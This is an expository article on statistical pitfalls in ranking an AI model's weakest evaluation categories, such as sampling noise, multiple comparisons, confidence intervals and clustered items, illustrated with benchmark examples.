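# Small-Sample Noise and Multiple Comparisons in Ranking a Model's Failure Categories

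## What ranking failure categories involves

Evaluators test an AI model by giving it a set of questions or tasks and grading the answers. An overall score doesn't show which kinds of problem the model gets wrong, so many evaluators also sort the test material by type and rank the types by the model's accuracy on each. They then report the lowest-ranked types as the model's weaknesses. *Model Slicing for Responsible AI* (Godfrey, Golab and colleagues, 2025) surveys the practice for predictive models in general. A type may hold only a few dozen questions, however, and a score based on so few can vary a good deal by chance. The lowest-ranked types can therefore include some that scored low by chance along with those that are truly hard for the model.

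Suppose a team runs a model on 1,000 graded items, divided into 40 categories of 25. The model gets 700 right, or 70%. The five lowest categories have 12, 12, 13, 13 and 14 right. Across all 40, the accuracies have a standard deviation (a measure of spread around the average) of 11 percentage points, while chance alone would give about 9 if every category were equally hard. The team plans to report the category ranked last, at 48%, as a weakness and collect training data for it. But another category has the same score and two more have only one more right answer, so there is already little basis for calling it the worst.

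### Items, categories and deficits

An *item* is one test question or task with a graded answer. A *category* is a named group of items that share a property, such as needing a unit conversion or dealing with contract law. Much of the literature calls this a "slice" or "subgroup". Categories can overlap, but in the team's test each item belongs to exactly one. A category's *deficit* is the model's overall accuracy minus its accuracy on the category, in percentage points. The bottom category has a deficit of 70 − 48 = 22 points, and the next four have 22, 18, 18 and 14.

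A worked example from Godfrey and colleagues shows how few errors can put a category at the bottom. They tabulate a loan-approval model's predictions for 16 applicants, 13 of them correct (81%), and rank every category with at least four applicants. Men aged 30 to 50 and European men rank lowest, each with two errors in four predictions (50% accuracy). The table has only three errors in total, and a random draw of four applicants would include at least two of them about 14% of the time. The table is only meant to explain the method, but the same problem occurs, more mildly, with 25 items per category.

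The team collects training data to improve the model on all items of this kind, including the ones users will send next month. The 25 items are a sample of those, so the 48% (12 out of 25) is exact for the sample but only an estimate for the whole category.

NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses "benchmark accuracy" for accuracy on the items in the test and "generalized accuracy" for accuracy across the broader universe of similar items. Estimates of generalized accuracy need wider margins because they must account for chance in which items were included in the test. NIST notes that two language models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. The same distinction applies to categories. The team's model did worse on these 25 items than on the other 975,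 but it may still be no worse at that kind of problem. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for comparing evaluations, treats any evaluation result as "a noisy estimate of an underlying population quantity". For a category, that quantity is its *true accuracy*.

Even the score on a fixed set of items can vary, since a model may answer the same question differently on a second run. NIST's analysis separates this variation from differences between questions. A set of models averaged roughly 83% on both word problems about small tables and judgments of logical validity, but their results were more consistent on individual table questions than on individual logic questions.

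### Where the categories come from

Some categories are set before the model is tested. The people who build the test label each item by subject, occupation or language, so the model's errors cannot influence the labels. *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional work tasks, covers 44 occupations, with at least 30 tasks for each in the full set and 5 for each in a smaller "gold" subset. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the results, puts the total at 1,320 tasks. A domain expert grades each task by ranking the model's work against a human expert's, without knowing which is which. In the gold subset, changing one verdict from a loss to a win raises an occupation's win rate by 20 percentage points. Fixed labels keep an evaluator from defining categories to fit the failures, but they don't reduce the noise from small counts or stop anyone from trying several sets of labels (occupation,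 sector, file format) and publishing whichever gives the most striking breakdown.

Where labels are missing or too coarse, evaluators let software form the groups. A clustering program puts similar items together, while a search program tries many ways of dividing the test and keeps the ones that score best on some measure. *TIDE* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a current example. The statistics depend on whether the program used the model's results to form the groups. If it used only the wording of the questions, its groups can be treated roughly like fixed labels. If it kept a grouping because accuracy differed between the parts, selection happened before the ranking began. The groupings it tried and dropped then affect the statistics too, even though they don't appear in the final list.

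In the newest approach to forming categories, a language model reads items that the tested model got wrong and describes what they have in common. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) includes the simplest version, which gives OpenAI's GPT-4o all the mishandled items at once and asks it to describe their shared properties. *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) offers a more elaborate example. Such descriptions are easy to read and may name a mechanism ("drops the second condition") where a label would name a topic. Before a description can be ranked, somebody has to decide which other items fit it, including items the model got right, so that its accuracy can be calculated. The failures that suggested the description cannot count as fresh evidence for it, because a group selected for wrong answers will score badly on those answers whatever the model's skill.

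### How often chance misleads

Suppose the team's bottom category were no harder than the test as a whole, so that the model had a 70% chance of getting each item right. It would then get 12 or fewer of the 25 items right about 1.7% of the time. This figure is the *p-value*, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the category were no harder than the comparison standard, here the overall 70%. A small p-value means that an ordinary category would seldom score so low. The 1.7% is often misread as the chance that the category is ordinary.

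The calculation also assumes that the team chose this category before looking at any scores, when in fact they looked at 40 and took the lowest. A score that would be surprising in a category named in advance is much less surprising as the lowest of 40. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) make this problem central to their work on auditing language models in *Measurement Under Selection*. They point out that when auditors examine many possible explanations for a model's errors, the strongest pattern may arise by chance.

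An *interval* gives the range of true accuracies that fit the observed score reasonably well. For 12 right out of 25, one common formula gives a 95% interval from about 30% to 67%. The 95% means that if someone used the formula repeatedly on categories chosen in advance, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true accuracy. A score of 48% is therefore compatible with a model that fails at this kind of problem two times in three and with one that fails one time in three, which call for rather different responses from the team.

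To turn scores into a list of weaknesses, the team needs a cut-off. Suppose it flags every category with a p-value of 5% or less, which with 25 items means 13 or fewer right. In the example, this rule flags four categories but not the one with 14 right. The rule can lead to two kinds of error. The first is a *false finding*, a reported weakness in a category that is no harder than the rest. Each category of ordinary difficulty has a 4.4% chance of producing a false finding, and a test with 40 categories has up to 40 such categories.

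A *missed finding* is a real weakness that goes unreported. For example, a category might have a true accuracy of 60%, a deficit of 10 points that users would probably notice. In a sample of 25 items, the model will still get 14 or more right 73% of the time, and the category won't be flagged. *Power* is the probability that a procedure detects a real deficit of a given size, so the rule's power for a 10-point deficit is 27%. Power has to be stated for a particular size because larger deficits are easier to detect. A stricter cut-off reduces both false findings and power, but with more items per category a team can reduce false findings and increase power at the same time. With power this low, an unflagged category may still have a real weakness that the sample was too small to detect.

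### What decisions rest on the ranking

The team in the example wants to know where to spend its training budget. There is some evidence that targeting weaknesses helps. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that training data aimed at identified weaknesses raised accuracy on a mathematics benchmark 2.5 times as much as data aimed at a generic capability. If the weakness is false, the team spends money on examples of a skill the model already has to the usual degree. The team may not notice the mistake, because a category picked for its low score tends to score higher on new items even without training, and the team will be inclined to credit the data. Missing a real weakness does less visible harm. The team spends the budget on another category, and the model stays bad at something that a few thousand examples might have fixed.

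Mistakes about a model's weaknesses have different consequences when they affect decisions about release. A developer might switch a model off for one kind of request, attach a warning, or send its outputs to a human reviewer. Godfrey and colleagues suggest something like human review for their loan model, saying that financial experts "may want to examine" its decisions on male applicants because accuracy there is low. In the toy table, the evidence for this weakness is nine men and three errors. If the weakness weren't real, the experts would spend hours on decisions no worse than the others, and one group of applicants would face extra scrutiny for no reason. Restricting a whole type of request because of a false weakness would take a working service away from people who need it. Missing a real weakness, on the other hand, exposes users to failures without warning. If the requests concern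 drug doses, that is plainly the worse mistake, and a developer can reasonably accept quite a few false alarms to avoid it.

For public claims about a model, reporting a false difference is worse than missing a real one, because a false claim is hard to take back. A buyer may pass over a suitable product, or its maker may have to answer for a flaw that isn't there. Missing a real difference also does harm, since a customer may think two models are interchangeable and discover otherwise after signing. Chen and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 trails OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on contract law reasoning, 77.8% to 88.9%, and they see contrasts of this kind as a direct guide to which capabilities to prioritize in deployment or further evaluation. The percentages alone don't support that use, because they don't show how many items were tested. Scores of 14 and 16 out of 18 would produce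 these percentages, and so would 84 and 96 out of 108, but the larger test would give much stronger evidence of a real difference.

The press quickly picks up such breakdowns. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) singled out plain-text tasks as the models' weakest on GDPval. Claude Opus 4.1 had a win rate of 14% on these tasks and GPT-5 had 22%, while Claude reached 46% on PDFs. That wide gap may well be real, but readers are likely to remember Claude as bad at plain text, and not how many tasks the 14% was based on.

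Some papers avoid drawing firm conclusions from small categories. *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (2026) describes a planned test of machine translation and language models on Oshindonga and Oshikwanyama, two languages spoken in Namibia. It acknowledges that scores on categories of about nine withheld items are noisy. The plan is to print intervals beside these scores, mark the small categories in a footnote, and keep the category scores out of any headline ranking. In *FailureScope*, Saban (2026) found a cluster of 10 dialogue tasks on which the tested GPT and Claude models failed between 88% and 97% of the time and DeepSeek's model never did. Saban reports this result as a hypothesis that needs a larger replication.

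## How far category scores spread by chance

The team's lowest category score is 48%, and the scores have a standard deviation of 11 points. To judge that spread, the team needs to know how much the scores would vary by chance if all 40 categories were equally hard.

### The standard error of a category's accuracy

Count a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and let p be the model's true accuracy on the category. The mark on a randomly chosen item is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Its *variance*, the average squared distance from p, is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). At p = 0.70 this comes to 0.21. If a category has n items with independent marks, their variances add up, so the number of right answers has variance np(1 − p). Dividing the number of right answers by n turns it into an accuracy and divides the variance by n². The square root of the result is the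 *standard error*, the typical distance between a category's observed accuracy and its true one:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

A category with 25 items and a true accuracy of 70% has a standard error of √(0.21/25) = 0.092, or 9.2 percentage points. Its measured score will differ from its true accuracy by 10 points or more 38% of the time.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the same formula for items drawn at random from a larger pool. It holds even when some items in a category are much harder than others. Like NIST, Miller separates the variance between items from the variance between runs on the same item. For items with one graded answer, the two parts always add up to p(1 − p).

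Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these parts data noise and prediction noise. The team can observe prediction noise by running the model again on the same 1,000 items, but a rerun can't reveal data noise because the items haven't changed. If a category scores 48% both times, it may simply contain unusually hard items.

### Forty equally hard categories

Suppose that all 40 categories have a true accuracy of 70%. Their observed scores will still differ by chance. If the scores follow a bell curve, the lowest of the 40 will on average be 2.16 standard errors below the mean and the highest equally far above it. That puts them at 70 − 2.16 × 9.2 = 50% and 70 + 2.16 × 9.2 = 90%. An exact calculation with whole items gives an average of 12.4 right answers for the lowest category and 22.1 for the highest, or about 50% and 88%. The team's two lowest categories have 12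 right answers each, less than half an item below the average lowest score when no category is weak.

The chance of seeing a score that low somewhere in the table takes three steps to work out:

1. A single category with a true accuracy of 70% gets 12 or fewer right with probability 0.0175.
2. It gets more than 12 right with probability 0.9825, and all 40 categories do so with probability 0.9825⁴⁰ = 0.49.
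3. At least one category therefore gets 12 or fewer right with probability 1 − 0.49 = 0.51.

So even if every category were equally hard, about half of all such tests would have at least one category that scored as low as the team's worst, and about 15% would have two or more.

A short simulation can check this by randomly reassigning the 700 right and 300 wrong marks among the items, which breaks any link between marks and categories.

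```
marks    = the 1,000 marks (700 ones, 300 zeros)
category = the category of each item (40 categories, 25 items each)

repeat 10,000 times:
    shuffle marks; leave category unchanged
    for each category c:
        score[c] = average of the marks now in c
    record the lowest score, the highest score
        and the standard deviation of the 40 scores

print the average lowest score and the average highest score
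print the share of rounds with a lowest score of 12/25 or less
print the share of rounds with a standard deviation of 11 points or more
```

In their audits, Repantis and colleagues apply this kind of shuffle to either the labels for one property at a time or the model's errors. Shuffling the errors leaves all the labels in place, so properties that tend to occur together still do, which matters when categories overlap. The shuffles can also provide p-values for individual categories.

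A similar problem arose when the UK government planned to rank English hospitals by avoidable deaths, using reviews of 2,000 deaths a year. In *Ranking hospitals on avoidable death rates derived from retrospective case record review*, Abel and Lyratzopoulos (2015) modelled 160 equally good hospitals, with 13 reviewed deaths in each and a 50% chance that reviewers would call a death preventable. The hospitals that looked worst would have 5.5 times as many deaths judged preventable as those that looked best. About eight hospitals would have 10 or more of their 13 deaths judged preventable. The 50% figure was a generous assumption, since earlier reviews had judged only about 5% of deaths preventable.

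The spread also depends on how finely the team divides its test. With ten equally hard categories of 100 items, the gap between the highest and lowest scores would average about 14 points. With 40 categories of 25, it would average about 39. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, simulated this problem for differences in a model's performance between social groups. They divided 5,000 people into 5 to 150 equal groups and tried six measures of spread, including the gap between the best and worst group. All six overstated the true differences, and the error grew with the number of groups. A developer who compares scores across 40 languages with scores across 15 age bands could therefore conclude that performance varies more across languages, even when the true variation is the same.

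### Small categories at both ends of the ranking

Few real tests have categories of equal size. At a true accuracy of 70%, the standard error is 14.5 points for a category of 10 items and 3.2 points for one of 200. The table shows how often categories of different sizes would reach an extreme score by chance.

| Items in category | Standard error (points) | Chance of scoring 50% or less | Chance of scoring 90% or more |
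|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.5 | 15% | 15% |
| 25 | 9.2 | 1.7% | 0.9% |
| 50 | 6.5 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 200 | 3.2 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

If a test includes categories of all these sizes, the smallest ones will tend to rank near the top and the bottom, even when all the categories are equally hard.

*The Most Dangerous Equation* (Wainer, 2007) is the classic account of this effect. The equation is the standard error of an average, σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the individual values and n is the number of values. Wainer credits it to Abraham de Moivre, who described it in 1730. One example is kidney cancer in US counties. The counties with the lowest rates and those with the highest are both mostly rural, and many of them border each other, so clean air and fresh food are unlikely to explain the low rates. Both groups have small populations. In a county of 100 people, a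 single kidney-cancer death in a year moves the rate from one of the lowest in the country to one of the highest.

Wainer also examines the case for small schools. Supporters had pointed out how many small schools were among the top performers. Wainer and a colleague looked at fifth-grade reading scores from 1,662 Pennsylvania schools. Six of the 50 best schools were among the smallest 3%, four times as many as expected if size made no difference. But nine of the 50 worst schools were also among the 50 smallest. Wainer blames ignorance of the equation for more than a billion dollars spent on making schools smaller. Size can also have a real effect. In 11th grade, students at larger schools scored higher on average, a trend that chance doesn't explain.

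Tests of language models show similar patterns. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams*, Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad (2026) gave four models 433 engineering questions in 13 subjects, with 19 to 50 questions per subject. GPT-5 scored highest in signals and systems and in electromagnetics, both at 87.5%, and lowest in advanced networks, at 67.5%. Each of these subjects had only 20 questions. They did not test the subject scores for significance, and they advise against interpreting differences of less than about 10 to 15 points.

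Using the same number of questions in each category can remove the size effect. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) does this for MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, by drawing 100 questions at random from each subject. No subject then ranks at the top or bottom just because it has fewer questions, but the larger subjects lose data, which makes their scores noisier. An evaluator who would rather keep all the questions can judge each category's score using the standard error for its size.

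### Testing the whole table

Before checking whether any one category is weak, the team can test whether the 40 scores vary more than chance would explain, usually with a *homogeneity test*. For each category, the team takes the difference between the category's accuracy and the overall accuracy, squares it, and divides by the squared standard error for a category of that size. The sum of the results is the homogeneity statistic. If all the categories were equally hard, the statistic would average about 39. This is the number of *degrees of freedom*, which is one less than the number of categories because the overall accuracy comes from the same 40 scores, so only 39 of them can vary freely around it.

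In the running example, the standard deviation between categories is 11 points, so the variance is 0.11² = 0.0121. Multiplying by 39 gives the sum of the squared differences, 0.472. Dividing that by the squared standard error, 0.0084, gives a statistic of about 56. With 39 degrees of freedom, chance alone would produce a statistic of 56 or more just under 4% of the time. That is moderate evidence that some categories really are harder than others. The team has run only one test so far, so it doesn't need to correct for having looked at 40 categories. It would need a correction if it had tried several ways of dividing the items and kept the one with the smallest p-value.

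The exam results show why the homogeneity test is worth running before interpreting subject scores as strengths and weaknesses. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores range from 68% to 87% across thirteen subjects. Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad asked each question in both Persian and English. If each question counts once, with its score averaged over the two languages, the homogeneity statistic is about 12 on 12 degrees of freedom, which is the average value when all subjects are equally hard.

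A large p-value doesn't prove that the categories are equally hard, however. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same calculation gives a statistic of about 20 and a p-value of about 0.07, which is above the usual 5% cut-off. Yet Claude got 83% on the 262 text-only questions and 54% on the 171 that came with a figure, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Because most subjects mix both kinds of question, the subject scores only partly reflect this difference, and a test across 13 subjects has less power to detect it than a direct comparison of the two kinds.

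### How much of the variation is real

The homogeneity test gives evidence that the categories differ, but the team also wants to know by how much. Since sampling noise is independent of the true accuracies, the variance of the observed scores is roughly the variance of the true accuracies plus the sampling variance. The team knows the observed variance and can calculate the sampling variance, so it can subtract:

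0.0121 − 0.0084 = 0.0037

The square root of 0.0037 is 0.061, so the true accuracies have a standard deviation of about 6 points, compared with 11 for the observed scores. Lum and colleagues recommend the same subtraction for differences between social groups and trace it to a 1954 paper by Cochran. If the result is negative, they set it to zero.

About 31% of the observed variance is real (0.0037 / 0.0121). Abel and Lyratzopoulos call this share the reliability of a set of scores. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Quality Indicators*, a study of breast cancer care in Dutch hospitals, uses a similar measure called "rankability" and classes anything below 50% as low.

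The 31% is also the correlation the team should expect between the category scores from two independent runs, if each run uses new items. Both runs would share the true accuracies, which have a variance of 0.0037, but each would have its own noise. The correlation is the shared variance divided by the total variance, 0.0037/0.0121 = 0.31. A second run on the same items would usually agree more closely with the first, because it would repeat the data noise that Wang describes.

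More items per category would make the ranking more reliable. If the true accuracies vary by 6 points, the team would need about 57 items in each category for half of the observed variance to be real. For three quarters of it to be real, the team would need about 170 items in each category, or 6,800 in all.

The 31% is a rough estimate. With 40 categories, a 95% interval for the real share runs from about 0 to 58%, so the true accuracies might hardly differ or might have a standard deviation of nearly 11 points.

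A common way to calculate such an interval is the *bootstrap*, in which an analyst draws items at random from the existing data, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the result many times. Each redraw adds a second round of sampling noise to the noise already in the scores. In the team's table, this would raise the variance between categories from 0.0121 to about 0.020. Subtracting the sampling variance only once would then leave about 0.012, more than three times the right answer. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups with identical true accuracy and found that none of the 95% bootstrap intervals made this way contained the true variance of zero. When they also corrected for the second round of noise, more than 99% of the intervals contained it.

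They then applied the method to a model that predicts from US census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They measured how many of the actual high earners the model identified in each racial and age group. The uncorrected intervals indicated clear differences between the groups, but the corrected intervals included zero, so the differences could have been due to chance.

The subtraction also assumes that the marks are independent, which they often aren't. For instance, several questions may refer to the same passage, and a model that misreads it will probably get more than one of them wrong. When Miller allowed for such clusters, the standard error became 1.1 times as large on RACE-H, 1.9 times on MGSM and 3 times on DROP. In the team's table, a standard error only 1.2 times as large would be 11 points, enough to account for all the variation between categories. If its items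 come in clusters, the team should calculate the sampling variance from whole clusters before treating any of the 31% as real.

### Real differences without a clear worst category

Even when the variation is real, the data may not show which categories are responsible. In *Reliability of league tables of in vitro fertilisation clinics*, Marshall and Spiegelhalter found that live birth rates differed substantially and significantly among 52 British fertility clinics, but that each clinic's rank was very uncertain. They call such ranks "extremely unreliable statistical summaries of performance", although they think further analysis may help identify a few institutions worth reviewing.

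The team's table has the same ambiguity. Suppose that 20 of the categories have a true accuracy of 64% and the other 20 have 76%. The average is 70% and the standard deviation is 6 points, in line with the team's estimate. Now suppose that four categories have a true accuracy of 52% and the other 36 have 72%. The average and standard deviation are the same. The homogeneity test and the variance split use only the overall spread, so they can't distinguish these two cases.

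The lowest scores also fit both possibilities. The team has two categories with 12 or fewer right. The average number of such categories would be 1.5 with the even split and 2 with four very weak categories.

The team's best action depends on which case it is in. If four categories are at 52%, the team has good reason to collect training data for these large weaknesses. If the categories split evenly, the one in last place is probably only 6 points below average and no worse than 19 others. About five of those 20 harder categories would score 72% or more, above the overall average, so the team would have no reason to suspect them.

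It is harder to tell two categories apart than to tell one from the average. The average of many categories has little noise, but a second category's score is about as noisy as the first's. Abel and Lyratzopoulos point out the same problem with hospitals, where those flagged as worse than average may not differ significantly from some that weren't. For two of the team's categories, the standard error of the difference is √2 × 9.2 = 13 points, so a gap has to reach about 25 points to be significant at the 5% level. The last-place category, at 48%, is therefore not significantly worse than one that scored 72%.

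## Measuring the uncertainty of one category's accuracy

The standard error of 9.2 points assumes a true accuracy of 70%. That assumption works for estimating how much scores could vary by chance if every category were equally hard. But the team doesn't know the model's true accuracy in the last-place category, so it can't put that value into the formula. It needs to work out which true accuracies fit the observed result of 12 right answers out of 25.

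### Where the textbook interval breaks down

The textbook 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed accuracy, because 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. The standard error is itself calculated from the observed accuracy. For 12 right out of 25, it is √(0.48 × 0.52/25) = 0.100, so the interval runs from 28.4% to 67.6%.

For 24 right out of 25, the 95% interval based on the standard error has an upper limit of 103.7%. For 25 out of 25, the standard error is √(1 × 0/25) = 0, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%, even though 25 items can't prove that the model never fails. A category with no right answers has the same problem, with an interval from 0% to 0%, and such categories matter most in a list of weaknesses. The method relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which says that averages of many independent values follow a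 bell curve. This approximation can be poor with only 25 marks, especially when nearly all of them are the same. *Don't use the CLT in LLM evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows both faults in real results from a 20-question test of tool use.

The textbook interval's reliability depends on the true accuracy. With 25 items and a true accuracy of 70%, the interval contains the true value 95% of the time, as intended. With a true accuracy of 95%, it does so only 72% of the time, mainly because the model gets all 25 items right in 28% of samples, and the interval then has zero width and misses the true value. So the method causes little error for the team's low scores, but it would cause much more in a test where the model is close to perfect on most categories.

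### The Wilson and Beta intervals

The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, avoids these faults by using a separate standard error for each possible true accuracy. It includes a value if the observed score lies within 1.96 standard errors of it, using the standard error calculated for that value. For example, if the model gets all 25 items right, a true accuracy of 90% has a standard error of 6 points. The observed 100% is 1.67 standard errors away, so the interval includes 90%.

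There is no need to try the values one by one, because a formula gives the two ends directly. With observed accuracy a, n items and z = 1.96, they are:

(a + z²/2n ± z√(a(1 − a)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 12 right out of 25:

1. z² is 3.84, so a + z²/2n = 0.48 + 0.077 = 0.557.
2. The square root is √(0.00998 + 0.00154) = 0.107, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.210.
3. The divisor is 1 + 3.84/25 = 1.154.
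4. The ends are (0.557 − 0.210)/1.154 = 0.300 and (0.557 + 0.210)/1.154 = 0.665.

The Wilson interval therefore runs from 30.0% to 66.5%.

The Beta interval comes from Bayesian statistics, which starts with a probability for each possible true accuracy and updates it with the data. The simplest starting point, or *prior*, treats every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After r right and w wrong answers, the updated probabilities follow a curve called Beta(1 + r, 1 + w). For the last-place category, this is Beta(13, 14), and its middle 95% runs from 29.9% to 66.6%.

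| Right answers | Textbook | Wilson | Beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 25 | 28.4% to 67.6% | 30.0% to 66.5% | 29.9% to 66.6% |
| 24 of 25 | 88.3% to 103.7% | 80.5% to 99.3% | 80.4% to 99.1% |
| 25 of 25 | 100% to 100% | 86.7% to 100% | 86.8% to 99.9% |

The Python library SciPy has both:

```
from scipy.stats import binomtest, beta

binomtest(12, 25).proportion_ci(0.95, method="wilson")
beta(1 + 12, 1 + 13).interval(0.95)
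```

The two intervals are nearly the same numerically, but the 95% means something different in each. If the team drew many samples and computed a Wilson interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true accuracy. The Beta interval has a 95% probability of containing the true accuracy, provided the prior was reasonable. A flat prior is debatable here because the team's 39 other categories average about 70%, which gives it little reason to think an accuracy of 5% is as likely as one of 70%. Bowyer and colleagues tested cases where the true accuracies fall in a narrower range than the prior assumes. The Beta intervals were too wide, but the problem faded fairly quickly as the number of items grew.

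Both intervals apply to a single category chosen before anyone saw the scores. They need to be wider to hold for all 40 categories at once, and a category picked for its low score needs a separate adjustment.

### How the intervals perform in simulations

An interval's *coverage* is how often it contains the true value. Bowyer and colleagues measured it by drawing 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 100%. For each one, they simulated 200 sets of results at each size: 3, 10, 30 and 100 items. They then calculated intervals at confidence levels from 80% to 99.5%. With few items, the textbook and bootstrap intervals fell well short of their stated coverage. The Wilson and Beta intervals stayed close to it at every size. The Clopper-Pearson interval, known as an "exact" method, contained the true value at least as often as stated but was wider than necessary.

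Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, ran a similar comparison to choose the default methods for evalstats, a software library for small evaluations. The simulations covered twelve true accuracies from 2% to 98%, with 2,000 repetitions for each combination of accuracy and sample size. The table gives the average coverage of intervals that should reach 95%.

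| Items | Textbook | Bootstrap | Wilson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 69% | 69% | 96% |
| 30 | 80% | 80% | 96% |
| 50 | 88% | 88% | 95% |
| 100 | 91% | 91% | 95% |

These averages make the textbook interval look worse than it would in many real tests, because seven of the twelve accuracies were either 10% or lower or 90% or higher. When Arawjo drew small samples from real benchmark results, the textbook interval covered the true value 85% of the time with 15 items and 91% with 30. The Wilson interval still did better, covering it 96% of the time at both sample sizes.

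For items scored right or wrong, Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval and strongly advises against bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items. Like the textbook method, the bootstrap gives an interval of zero width when all 25 answers are correct, because every resample contains only correct answers. Miller recommends the textbook formula and considers the bootstrap unnecessary for ordinary averages, but this advice assumes a large number of questions.

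The evalstats library reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. The team's categories of 25 items meet this minimum, but the nine-item categories in the Oshindonga and Oshikwanyama benchmark and the five tasks per occupation in GDPval's gold subset would not. Arawjo describes the limit as only loosely based on the simulations. The Wilson formula still works at 14 items, but its intervals become too wide to be much use as the number of items falls. For example, five correct answers out of 10 give an interval of 24% to 76%.

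### What to compare the category with

Whether a category counts as weak depends on the standard, and the simplest standard is a fixed threshold. If a product needs at least 60% accuracy on every kind of request, the team can check whether the category's interval lies entirely below 60%. Here it does not, because the Wilson interval extends to 66.5%. A model with a true accuracy of exactly 60% would get 12 or fewer right about 15% of the time. A fixed threshold has no sampling error, and it suits release decisions, where the model has to be good enough regardless of its other scores.

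Rankings usually compare each category with the model's overall accuracy. The last-place category's p-value of 1.7% came from this comparison, which treated the overall 70% as exact. But that 70% is an estimate with a standard error of about 1.4 points, and it includes the category's own 25 items. Comparing the category with all the other items avoids both problems. The model got 688 of those 975 items right, or 70.6%, so the gap is 22.6 points instead of 22.

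The comparison is now between two separate groups, so it needs a different test. Fisher's exact test gives the probability that a random draw of 25 items from the 1,000 would include 12 or fewer of the 700 right answers. That probability is 1.6%, almost the same as before. To get an interval for the gap, Bowyer and colleagues recommend drawing a few thousand values from each group's Beta curve and subtracting them in pairs. For the team, the middle 95% of the differences runs from about 4 to 41 points.

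For a category with 25 of 1,000 items, it hardly matters whether its accuracy is compared with overall accuracy or with accuracy on the remaining items. The choice matters more for large categories, because their own items make up more of the overall figure. If a test has N items and a category has n of them, the gap between the category's accuracy and that of the other items is its deficit against overall accuracy multiplied by N/(N − n). For a category that makes up half the test, a deficit of 10 points means a gap of 20. In the loan example from Godfrey and colleagues, the model's accuracy for men aged 30 to 50 is 31 points below its overall accuracy and 42 points below its accuracy for the other 12 applicants, 11 of whom it judged correctly.

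Both of these relative standards also depend on the other items in the test. If the team added 500 easy items, the last-place category's deficit would grow even though the model was no worse at it.

### Items that are not independent

All the intervals so far assume that the marks are independent. They are usually too narrow when items come in clusters, such as questions about one passage or versions of one problem with different numbers.

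The *effective sample size* is the number of independent items that would give the same precision as the actual sample. If the n items come in clusters of m, it is n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where ρ measures how alike the marks within a cluster are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark of maintenance decisions for industrial equipment, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule and a ρ of about 0.9, so its thousands of questions have an effective sample size of only about 130. Accounting for the clustering widens the interval from ±1.2 points to ±7.5, too wide to separate three leading models that are within one point of each other.

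Miller gives a way to calculate the standard error directly from clustered marks:

clustered standard error = √(SE² + (1/n²) × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

SE is the ordinary standard error, s is an item's mark, and s̄ is the average mark. The sum runs over every pair of different items in the same cluster, counting each pair in both orders. When items in a cluster tend to be right or wrong together, the terms in the sum are mostly positive, and the resulting standard error is larger than SE.

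Suppose the team's last-place category consists of five passages with five questions each, and the model gets 5, 4, 2, 1 and 0 right. There is a shortcut to the same answer:

1. At 48% accuracy, each passage should have 2.4 right answers. The differences from 2.4 are 2.6, 1.6, −0.4, −1.4 and −2.4.
2. The squares of these differences add up to 17.2.
3. The square root of 17.2 is 4.15, and dividing by 25 items gives 0.166.

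The standard error is 16.6 points instead of 10.0. The variance is therefore 2.76 times as large, so the effective sample size is 25/2.76, or about 9. With 9 in place of 25, the Wilson formula gives an interval from about 21% to 76%. This includes 70%, so the result is no longer much evidence of a weakness in this category.

Even that interval is rough, because five passages are too few to show how much passages vary. Bowyer and colleagues simulated between 2 and 60 clusters of five questions each. With few clusters, the clustered standard error did not give correct coverage, and neither did methods that ignored the clusters, including Wilson. Only a Bayesian model in which each cluster has its own accuracy worked for every number of clusters tested. For a category with so few sources, finding new passages would help more than any formula.

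### When a few problems dominate a category

*Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) tested twelve models on mathematical word problems in eleven languages. The 2,316 graded answers came from only eight problem structures with different numbers filled in, so the answer count hides how clustered the data are. Native speakers reviewed a sample of the answers, and for 142 wrong ones they decided whether the model had noticed an important detail and then dropped or misused it. A language model that graded the same answers reported this kind of failure 1.81 times as often as the reviewers did.

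But 57 of the 142 answers came from just two distinct problems. Without them, the ratio fell to 1.17. Beesetty read the two problems and found that the Bengali and Chinese translations were defective. In the English version, each of Ibrahim's dogs has "13 puppies with spots". The translations left out "with spots", so in one of the problems 702 puppies no longer counted as spotted. The reference answer was 89%, while the translated text supported 11%. The grader therefore marked the models wrong for correctly answering the translated question.

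All twelve models scored 0% on these problems in both languages, including three that scored above 67% overall. Bengali appeared nowhere else in the test, so a ranking by language would have put it last. Treating the roughly two dozen Bengali answers as independent would give a Wilson interval from 0 to about 14%, which would look like overwhelming evidence that the models can't do maths in Bengali. The clustered formula wouldn't help either, because every mark is the same and so the standard error is zero.

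An automatic check that compared the numbers in each translation also missed the defect, because all the numbers were still there. Before a category is reported as weak, someone should count its distinct sources and read the items.

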